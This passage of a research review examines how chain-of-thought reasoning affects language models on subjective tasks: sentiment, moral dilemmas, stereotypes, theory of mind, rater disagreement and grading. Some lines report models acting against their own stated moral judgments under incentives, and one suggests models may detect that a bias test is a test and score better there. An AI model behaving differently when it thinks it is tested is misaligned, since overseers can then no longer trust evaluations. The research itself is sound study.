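Interrupting a chain of reasoning gives better evidence, because it shows what the model would have answered had it stopped earlier. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six models, sampling 16 answers at each stopping point. Overthinking was most common on a mathematics benchmark, where it lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. It was less common on difficult science questions but lowered accuracy by 17 points. Even on questions with right answers, the amount of wasted reasoning is a poor indicator of the harm it does.

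The best length of reasoning also depends on the model. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that this length gets shorter as models become more capable, so a limit that suits one model may not suit its successor.

### Self-doubt, distraction and accumulated error

Further reasoning sometimes leads a model to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined such cases, only in mathematics and science, and found that the model seemed to be genuinely reconsidering in 67.5% of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a related problem with questions that lack a necessary fact. Models often identify the gap early but keep speculating about what the user meant.

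The survey also reports evidence that overthinking often starts when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. This could matter a lot for judgments of tone or emotion, where the first answer may be better.

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to use irrelevant details. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest replies and 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less with the length of its reasoning.

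Some of Gema and colleagues' results fit the idea of a mathematical habit. They disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, and models recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When they added distracting statements that made the puzzle harder to recognize, o3 did better.

The task closest to a subjective judgment was predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, though even this has a right answer because the grades are recorded. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of students and their grades largely fixed this. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning.

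A model grading an answer can be misled by the reasoning in it. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small Qwen model marked students' answers to mathematics problems. When its token limit was raised from 10 to 8,192, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. The extra errors were mostly on answers with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final result, because the model followed the student's argument instead of checking the result. On a test of what pronouns refer to, another small Qwen model improved from 71.4% to 94.6% with more room to reason. These results reverse the usual pattern, in which reasoning helps on mathematics and hurts on language.

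In tasks that require exact steps, small errors also add up. If each step is right 98% of the time, a chain of 30 steps is entirely right only about 55% of the time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate per step itself rises as the text gets longer, because the model retrieves the current state of the problem less reliably. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30.

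Puzzles with more moves are harder anyway, so these figures do not show that longer reasoning hurts performance on a given puzzle. Guo and colleagues also limit their theory to problems with a single correct state at every step, and say it makes no prediction about open-ended or approximate tasks. Judging whether a message is rude involves no such states, and one weak observation along the way need not make the final judgment wrong.

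### Overthinking in judgments of sentiment

Few studies of overthinking use human judgments as the standard, and those that do mostly concern sentiment. *Task Complexity Matters* describes how reasoning models given a clearly positive film review would bring up a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally switch their verdict to negative. Weighing details in the same way helped them distinguish similar emotions, such as disappointment and sadness.

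This description comes from reading the models' outputs, and the scores are less clear. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest loss on film reviews, scoring 78.0% without examples, compared with 97.9% for its non-reasoning counterpart. With examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3%. When the researchers turned thinking on and off in the same model, it scored higher with thinking on in 9 of 14 comparisons, mostly by half a point or less.

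Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, varied the amount of reasoning more directly. They asked models to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and scored the answers against the majority label from five to eight annotators. The prompts asked for a direct answer, for short or long reasoning before the label, or for the label followed by an explanation. The table shows macro-F1 for sentences on which all annotators agreed and for those on which only 50% to 65% did.

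| Prompt | GPT-4.1, all agreed | GPT-4.1, 50–65% agreed | GPT-4o, all agreed | GPT-4o, 50–65% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.890 | 0.552 | 0.895 | 0.561 |
| Short reasoning, then label | 0.776 | 0.504 | 0.841 | 0.548 |
| Long reasoning, then label | 0.799 | 0.534 | 0.866 | 0.505 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.830 | 0.537 | 0.865 | 0.560 |

Direct answers matched the annotators best in every column, and short reasoning reduced the match more on the clear sentences than on the ambiguous ones. Vamvourellis and Mehta call this overthinking, but the results do not form an inverted U. A model that simply reasons too much should do worse the longer it reasons, yet long reasoning did better than short reasoning in three of the four columns.

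The last row suggests that much of the harm may come from the wording of the prompt. When the label comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. Yet on the clear sentences, asking for an explanation afterward still lowered the score by 0.060 for GPT-4.1 and 0.030 for GPT-4o, more than half of what each lost with short reasoning. A study that compared only direct answers with reasoning would have attributed all of the harm to the reasoning.

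## Whether reasoning helps with emotions, moral values and other people's minds

Naming the emotions in a message, settling a moral dilemma and working out what somebody else believes are all harder than labelling a film review positive or negative. The four views differ on how reasoning should affect each. If reasoning helps only where there is something to calculate, it should add little here, except perhaps on puzzles about who knows what. If the harm comes from putting a judgment into words, judgments of emotion should suffer most, because people find it hard to say why a message sounds sad. Researchers who blame mathematical training would expect a better kind of reasoning to help with all three, and those who think every judgment has parts would expect almost any careful reasoning to help.

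### Emotions and moral values in short texts

Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, gave six models two labelling tasks. In one, the model named the emotions in a text, choosing from seven groups such as anger, joy and fear. In the other, it picked out the moral values at stake from a list of six, including care, loyalty and authority. A text could have several labels. The models' labels were judged against those chosen by human annotators.

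Every prompt contained worked examples. Some showed only texts and their labels, while others also included an expert's reasoning linking each text to its label. This reasoning did not improve performance on moral values. On emotions, it helped the smallest model a great deal but barely helped the strongest ones.

To find out why, Chochlakis and colleagues scrambled the examples by drawing the texts, labels and reasoning independently, so a complaint about a landlord might appear with reasoning about a wedding and the label "fear". Such a prompt still shows what the task is and which labels exist, but not how to label a text. A model's answers to it therefore reveal its *prior*, the answers it gives by default once it recognizes the kind of task. They then checked whether the model's answers after unscrambled examples were closer to the human labels or to this prior.

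The larger models gave answers closer to the prior, while scrambling the reasoning changed the less capable models' answers more. Even after scrambled examples, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations about emotions that expert readers found reasonable for 89% of texts, compared with 95% after proper examples.

The comparison with the prior is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two runs of one model will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a crowd's labels, especially on texts where people disagree. Each test set also had only 100 texts, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The experiment does show that strong models failed to pick up the experts' way of reasoning, which suggests that a few good examples are unlikely to correct the kind of reasoning a model uses. It doesn't show that a model's own reasoning has no effect, because the models also wrote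 out their reasoning after the scrambled examples.

Later work is a little more favorable to reasoning. *Task Complexity Matters* reports small gains from reasoning on fine-grained emotions. This fits poorly with the view that reasoning harms judgments by putting them into words, since that view predicts harm on emotions in particular.

### Counting lives

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. They asked models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then give reasons. For dilemmas with groups of different sizes, they scored each model from 0 (always saved the single person) to 1 (always saved the larger group). The average score was 0.641 when models decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

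The stated reasons seemed to shift in the opposite direction. Samway and colleagues had another model classify them as being about consequences, such as the number of lives saved, or duties, such as protecting the vulnerable. Duties came up more in reasoning written before the decision than in explanations written after it.

The sorting probably explains much of this. It classifies the principle that all lives have equal value as a duty, but anyone who accepts that principle has a good reason to save five people instead of one. Models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that decides without reasoning first relies on associations with types of people, such as doctors and criminals, and that reasoning weakens the influence of those associations.

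They also compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to reason first. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often, by 0.02 to 0.29 on the same scale. Both sides reasoned, so the difference must come from something else, most likely training. This supports the view that training shapes the kind of reasoning a model does. But comparing group sizes is also the one part of these dilemmas that resembles arithmetic, so the result also fits Sprague and colleagues' view.

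Other forms of deliberation may have a similar effect. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models were more willing to accept harm for the greater good when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups than when they answered alone.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl suggested that better reasoning might make models' answers more utilitarian in general, meaning that they favor whatever does the most good overall. Himmelreich (2026) retested this idea on two classic cases in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge. The table shows the percentage of answers that favored sacrificing one person to save five. The last two models are reasoning models.

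| Model | Lever, original prompt | Lever, case described in full | Footbridge, case described in full | Footbridge, "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 43 | 9 |

The original prompt didn't describe the trolley problem. It contained only its name and the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o mostly refused or gave no clear answer, so it appeared to oppose pulling the lever. Once the prompt described the case, the difference between the two kinds of model disappeared.

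When the prompt described the footbridge case, the reasoning models endorsed pushing more often, but the last column shows that this result is fragile. GPT-4o-mini's answers may not be meaningful either, because it kept answering yes to the lever question after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no. GPT-4o's rate on an identical prompt also fell from 30% to 14% within nine days. Because the answers are so unstable, comparing separate models on one wording provides very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

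### Turning thinking on in one model

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five recent models each judge 100 dilemmas three times with thinking on and three times with it off, or at the lowest setting available. The majority verdict changed between the two settings on 1% of dilemmas for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

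Even these small numbers may overstate the effect, because verdicts sometimes varied between repeated runs in the same mode. However, Claude averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so its result is weak evidence about long deliberation.

The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and that label changed on 9% to 19% of dilemmas. Madur takes this to mean that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But there were six labels and only two possible verdicts, so the labels could more easily change by chance.

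Verdicts on everyday quarrels shifted much more. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four ordinary models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models either gave a verdict and then explained it, or explained first. Changing the order altered 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, while repeating the same prompt altered only about 8%. Models blamed everyone or no one in 20.5% of verdicts when they explained first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first.

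Reasoning may not account for the whole shift, because a change with no moral content had just as large an effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed, and the models blamed one side more often. The direction of the shift is therefore more informative than its size. Weighing both sides in writing seems to spread the blame, as one would expect if a judgment has parts that a quick answer can skip.

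Models trained to reason weren't clearly more consistent. Across the three prompt formats, 19.4% of their verdicts changed. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three formats, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the inconsistency, so this difference is not good evidence that rechecking does harm.

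### Closer to people, or better than people

Madur's experiment and the Reddit study show that verdicts change, but not whether they get closer to what people think. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people, using the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about unavoidable car crashes. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the age of the people at risk and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto measured how much a change, such as from elderly to young, altered the chance that the model would save someone. These nine numbers make up the model's moral profile, and its distance from the average human profile measures how much the model's judgments differ from people's.

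Reasoning models' judgments were closer to people's than those of ordinary models of the same size, but mainly when the models were small. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and that the advantage disappears at around 550 billion.

This is the best evidence here that reasoning can bring moral verdicts closer to people's, and it counts against the idea that reasoning in words generally makes them worse. However, the evidence comes from comparing many different models. Writing out the reasoning may also just help small models keep track of who is standing where, much as Sprague and colleagues suggested for the moral-scenarios questions.

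Whether a smaller distance is an improvement depends on what the model is used for. Suppose reasoning leads a model to ignore social status where most people would favor a doctor over a criminal. The change is an error if the model is used to predict or represent what people think, but it may be an improvement if the model is used to give moral advice, and people might endorse it themselves after thinking it over. Himmelreich cites research in which people who deliberate become more utilitarian, so becoming more utilitarian could bring a model closer to people's considered views but further from their first reactions.

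The average verdict is often a weak standard. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators chose the right action in 100 dilemmas, and any two of them agreed only about two thirds of the time. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed almost completely (0.92) on what would benefit the person described. A model that departs from the majority on dilemmas like these often agrees with a sizeable minority.

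But defenders of reasoning need an independent test of whether a departure is an improvement, and consistency is one. Madur gave each model ten cases in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or age. Thinking reduced the number of cases with conflicting verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for each of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. These changes favor reasoning, but they amount to only four cases in all.

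*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgments when they have an incentive not to. Two models showed a gap between what they judged right and what they did. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting narrowed the gap more than asking them to restate the situation in detail with the same token budget. So the content of the reasoning mattered as well as the amount, as researchers who attribute failures to the kind of reasoning would expect. In one of the models, OLMo-3, merely naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect.

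### Stereotypes and harmful questions

Few people would want a model to match the average first reaction on questions involving social bias, but early results suggested that reasoning made models more biased. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested models on stereotypes and harmful questions, and found that a step-by-step prompt made harmful or undesirable output significantly more likely. The effect was larger in bigger models but smaller in models that followed instructions better. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the result shows how reasoning can go wrong but may not describe current systems.

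Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite a stereotyped answer, to test models trained to reason. In one question, a Muslim person and a Mormon person both run from the scene shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who probably planted it. The right answer is that there is not enough information. A small DeepSeek-R1 model leaned toward that answer at first, then brought up associations between Muslims and terrorism, and finally chose the Muslim.

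The table compares two R1 models with ordinary models of the same family and size. The last column shows how often the model's choice went against the stereotype when it picked one of the two people even though the question was ambiguous. Higher is better in every column.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Correct, ambiguous questions | Correct, clear questions | Picks that went against the stereotype |
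|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 82% → 90% | 79% → 95% | 56% → 51% |
| Qwen, 32B | 93% → 95% | 93% → 97% | 34% → 51% |

Wu and colleagues' numbers look better than their conclusion that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias. The last column improves considerably for the larger pair, and it doesn't account for how rarely the reasoning models picked anyone on ambiguous questions. If every wrong answer to those questions named one of the two people, stereotyped answers fell from about 8% to 5% of ambiguous questions for the smaller pair and roughly halved for the larger one.

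OpenAI's figures, which Wu and colleagues also report, suggest the opposite. The reasoning model o3-mini was right on 82% of ambiguous questions, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, but it was right on 96% of clear ones, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. It seems to give a definite answer more often, whether or not the facts support one. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

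Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each step of reasoning about age, and the reasoning behind wrong answers had more stereotyped steps. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) identifies two patterns in reasoning that fails on BBQ: repeating a stereotype and adding irrelevant information. Both appear in the bomb example.

To test whether the stereotyped steps cause the errors, Wu and colleagues deleted them and gave the remaining reasoning to an ordinary model, whose accuracy rose. But they used only questions where the original reasoning had led to a wrong answer, so deleting almost any part of it might have helped. They needed to compare this with deleting steps at random.

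Reasoning helps most clearly on indirect tests of bias. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, a model saw a mixed list of words about careers and families and had to write a name such as Ben or Julia next to each. A score of 1 means it gave every career word to the man and every family word to the woman, and 0 means no overall bias. Across 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, reasoning reduced the average score from 0.488 to 0.299.

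Almost all of the reduction came from two model families. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when thinking was on, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Llama barely changed.

The researchers had expected reasoning to have a broader effect. It had made models worse at the grammar task, apparently by disrupting patterns they had learned without stating them, and stereotypes might be similar patterns. So the researchers repeated the test with neutral words that tend to appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning had no detectable effect on those associations.

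That is evidence against the view that verbal reasoning generally interferes with intuition. A more likely explanation is that developers had trained some models to avoid social stereotypes, and reasoning helped those models apply that training. The models may also have detected that the task was a test of bias, in which case the lower score might not hold in less obvious situations.

### What other people believe

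*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tested nine models on three benchmarks of this ability. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects and deceive each other. Its questions involve up to four layers of belief, such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO covers the mental states of people in a conversation. ToMBench is broader and includes emotions and desires. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for an ordinary model and then for a reasoning model.

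| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

These results fit poorly with two of the views. HiToM is the benchmark most like a logic puzzle, so reasoning should have helped there, but accuracy was lower with reasoning in three of five comparisons. And if explaining hurt judgments of feeling, the reasoning models should have done worse on ToMBench, but they did better in every comparison.

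The researchers blame long deliberation, and their results seem to strongly support that explanation. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B with thinking on scored 48.1%, but 70.6% when they stopped it at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

A cap on reply length may explain this instead. The researchers limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, the same range where R1's errors were concentrated. A model still reasoning when it reached the cap would have given no answer and been marked wrong. Stopping it earlier would then help simply because it would give an answer.

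The evidence that moderate reasoning helps is stronger for ordinary models. A step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3%, and raised Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. The cap on reply length can't explain these gains, because longer replies are more likely to be cut off.

The answer options also mattered. HiToM questions can list 15 possible containers, and reasoning models often tried to justify each one. Without the options, R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Checking 15 options also uses tokens, so the token cap may have contributed to R1's lower score with them. But if reasoning models do tend to look for a way to justify every option, that matters for graders, which usually choose between options.

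Thinking looks more useful in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 questions that are easy for people but hard for models. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street. In the category on social intent, where a literal reading misses what someone means, turning thinking on raised accuracy by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 20 categories, the gain was only about 3 points for each model. Tang suggests that thinking lets a model reconsider its first, literal reading.

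Those large gains come from five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported total of 300 responses per model implies three, or 15 responses in each category. On that count, GPT-5.4 gained four correct responses and Claude gained five. GPT-5.4 also lost 26.7 points on simple physics, so swings of this size may partly be noise. Still, both models gained most in the same category, which is encouraging. The result fits the view that a judgment can have parts worth working through even when there is nothing to calculate. But Tang chose questions with one clear answer, and what people mean by a remark is often open to dispute.

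## Whether reasoning hides disagreement and uncertainty

When people disagree about what a remark means or whether it is offensive, a model can be right or wrong about how much they disagree. Suppose 60% of raters call a post hateful, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 95%. Both models identify the majority view, but the second overestimates its share by 35 percentage points.

That model also makes the post look uncontroversial. If a share p of raters say yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. The true variance here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but a prediction of 95% implies 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A moderation team that used this model to find disputed posts for human review would miss this one. The same kind of error matters wherever a model is used in place of a group of people, such as voters, shoppers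 or readers of a story.

### Predicting how raters will split

Ni and colleagues had language models predict such splits. They tested ordinary (RLHF) models with and without a chain of thought, and reasoning (RLVR) models. They ran each of these three conditions at five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with and without worked examples, and with two ways of obtaining a prediction, for a total of 60 setups. The data covered hate speech, chatbot preferences and emotions, with three separate datasets for positive, negative and ambiguous emotions.

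They used two measures of success:

- *Variance correlation* is high when a model expects more disagreement on the items where raters disagreed more.
- *Distributional alignment* is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of raters who said yes. Lower is better, despite the name.

Each measure catches errors that the other misses. If the true figure is 80%, a prediction of 20% has the right variance but a gap of 0.6. A model that always predicts 50% has a small gap on disputed items, even though its prediction is the same for every item.

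Ni and colleagues drew 1,000 items at random from each dataset. They also drew 200 divided items, on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority.

Asking a model to state the percentage worked much better than asking for a label ten times and counting the answers. On divided items, the stated percentage was closer in 98% of comparisons. But the repeated prompt asked which label most raters would choose. A model that follows that instruction should give the same label every time, so the counts were bound to understate disagreement. The results below all use stated percentages.

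On divided items, the RLVR models' estimates were closer than those of their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons, but prompting the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70%. That improvement is evidence against the view that putting a judgment into words is harmful in itself. Ni and colleagues suspect that RLVR training causes the harm, because it rewards a model for finding the one right answer, and these questions have several defensible answers.

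### How far the training is to blame

The contrast is less sharp than the two percentages suggest. The 18% comes from comparing each reasoning model with the better of the ordinary model's two results, with direct answers or chain of thought. Against direct answers alone, the reasoning models won about half the time. Prompted reasoning also helped less often when the prompt contained worked examples, improving 11 of 25 estimates, compared with 24 of 25 without them.

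The table shows results for the three emotion datasets without worked examples, averaged over the five model sizes.

| Type of answer | Gap on divided posts: positive | Negative | Ambiguous | Variance correlation on random posts: positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.096 |
| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.329 | 0.116 |
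| Reasoning model | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.121 |

Prompted reasoning gave the smallest gaps on divided posts. But on random posts, the reasoning models identified which posts divide people about as well as the others, or slightly better, and their estimates were closer in 62% of comparisons.

A model can do well on the divided items by always predicting an even split. The true share on these items always lies between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 0.17. Every average gap in the table is larger. When Ni and colleagues looked at hate-speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3 differed most, V3 had predicted the more even split in 87.5% of cases. The reasoning models may therefore do poorly partly because they tend to avoid predicting even splits in general.

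Four of the five reasoning models also had no RLVR training of their own. DeepSeek trained these smaller models to imitate R1's output. They beat the better of the ordinary model's two modes in only 4 of 40 comparisons, whereas R1 did so in 5 of 10, though two of those wins were by just 0.001. If RLVR directly caused the problem, R1 should have done worst.

The chain-of-thought prompt for ordinary models also included an instruction to focus on how clear or ambiguous the post was. The reasoning models instead got the prompt used for direct answers, which mentioned possible disagreement but gave no guidance on what to reason about. A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same guidance.

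Ni and colleagues read 40 pairs of outputs and arrived at a more specific explanation. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model considered people of different backgrounds. For example, R1 reasoned that "the left" is not a protected group, so raters would agree that an attack on it was not hate speech. V3 predicted that some people on the left would take offence. This fits the idea that training on mathematics encourages rigid rule-following, although the researchers chose posts on which the two models disagreed strongly.

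V3's broader view did not always help. Ordinary models tended to treat capital letters and exclamation marks as signs of hate. One gave a nationalist slogan in capitals a score of 0.6, and a reasoning model gave it 0.3, but no human rater had called it hateful.

The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than the kind. Ni and colleagues made reasoning models think for longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with "Wait". The longer chains gave closer estimates on items people disagreed on in 60% of comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't show that longer reasoning helps, but if overthinking were the problem, the estimates should have become worse.

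Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models express confidence in their own answers more accurately. This is consistent with Ni and colleagues' findings, because a model can be rightly confident about which label the majority chose without accurately predicting the size of that majority.

Models can learn about disagreement more directly from human ratings. Ni and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict how human raters split on 2,000 emotion posts. Its variance correlation for negative emotions was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the best large model. On chatbot replies, however, it was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, apply the same idea to graders, rewarding them in training for assigning probabilities that match the spread of human ratings. They report closer matches than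 with ordinary training on the majority label.

### Two scores with the same peak

A grader's uncertainty can also disappear when software reads its score. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible token, including each number on the scale. Most graders report only the most likely number, the *mode*. The alternative is the *mean*, the average of all the scores weighted by their probabilities.

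Suppose a grader assigns these probabilities to two replies on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 3 | 3.85 |
| B | 20% | 35% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2.25 |

The modes tie at 3, although the grader clearly favors A, and the means reflect that preference. If the grader instead reasons first, settles on "adequate" both times, and puts 96% of the probability on 3, the means will be almost equal and little of the preference will remain.

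Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and mode of graders' score distributions, using four graders and two benchmarks of human preferences. The mean identified the preferred reply more often than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored replies directly on a nine-point scale, both replies had the same mode in 17% of pairs. The mean still identified the preferred reply in 72% of those pairs.

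Asking for a short explanation before the score made the distributions much narrower. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how accuracy on RewardBench (in percent) changed from direct scoring to scoring after an explanation.

| Grader | Using the mode | Using the mean |
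|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 69.6 | 79.3 → 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.1 → 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 → 64.3 | 75.2 → 64.6 |

On average, reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with the mode and 6.5 with the mean, so a researcher who recorded only the mode would have missed most of the harm. Reasoning also did harm beyond matters of taste, lowering Llama's accuracy with the mean from 81.9% to 70.2% on pairs that test mathematics and code. This counts against the view that reasoning reliably helps on such subjects, though these graders wrote only brief explanations and did not work out their own solutions.

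GPT-4o lost very little, and the result did not hold for every way of judging. When the smaller graders chose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, they usually did better with an explanation. Llama's accuracy on MT-Bench, the other benchmark, rose from 76.5% to 80.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies is harder for a small model, so the help from reasoning can outweigh the information it loses.

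### What a narrow distribution leaves out

The narrowing can occur even when the model hasn't resolved its uncertainty. A grader could write many explanations of the same reply, some of which might focus on a factual slip and lead to a 2, and others on the clear style and lead to a 4. Once the grader has written one explanation, its probabilities cluster around the score that fits that explanation. The total variance of the scores is the average variance within each explanation plus the variance between the explanations' mean scores, and a single explanation shows only the variance within it.

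Sampling many explanations and averaging their scores should recover some of the disagreement and uncertainty that a single explanation hides. Wang and colleagues did not try this, so their results show a drawback of relying on one short chain of thought and may not apply to a grader that averages many.

A wider distribution also does not necessarily reflect human disagreement. Wang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's scores were more spread out on the MT-Bench comparisons where people disagreed more. The rank correlation was about 0.2 with reasoning and 0.25 without it. When GPT-4o rated single replies directly, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness but about zero for complexity and verbosity. Much of the spread must therefore come from something other than human disagreement.

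Direct scoring came somewhat closer than scoring with reasoning to the split in human verdicts. Wang and colleagues turned GPT-4o's mean scores into a prediction for each MT-Bench comparison and measured how far it was from the average of the human verdicts. The mean squared error was 0.097 for direct scoring and 0.115 with reasoning.

Reasoning can help a model describe a disagreement and still make its own verdict more one-sided. This could explain the apparent conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that prompted reasoning helps ordinary models predict a split. Ni and colleagues asked how other people would divide, so listing reasons for disagreement was part of the task. Wang and colleagues asked for the grader's own verdict, and an explanation of a verdict tends to support one side.

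*Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the distribution of opinion that a model states with the one implied by its token probabilities, for the same question and social group. The two can differ even on which answer is most popular, so a study that uses only one may miss what the other would show.

### Pooling several graders

When several graders score the same text, the usual method is to reduce each grader's probability distribution over scores to one number and average the numbers. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the full distributions first. Two graders might both give a 4, one with nearly all its probability on 4 and the other with its probability spread across 3, 4 and 5. JudgeMoE uses that difference to set each grader's weight for that text, then multiplies the weighted probabilities together and computes a single expected score from the result.

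With six small graders, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores over ten test conditions from 0.304, when every grader had equal weight, to 0.383. The gain over the best single grader was 0.042, which could be due to chance. Across 16 conditions, including six the researchers added later, this gain was 0.039 and statistically significant.

JudgeMoE's method uses uncertainty to find a better single score, but it does not preserve a minority view. Because it multiplies probabilities, one grader can nearly rule out a score by giving it a low probability. Suppose one grader splits evenly between 4 and 5, and another puts 99% on 4 and 1% on 5. A plain average leaves about 25% on 5, while JudgeMoE's formula, with equal weights, leaves about 4%. A team that wants to know how far opinions differ would need to keep the separate distributions.

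### Simulated survey respondents

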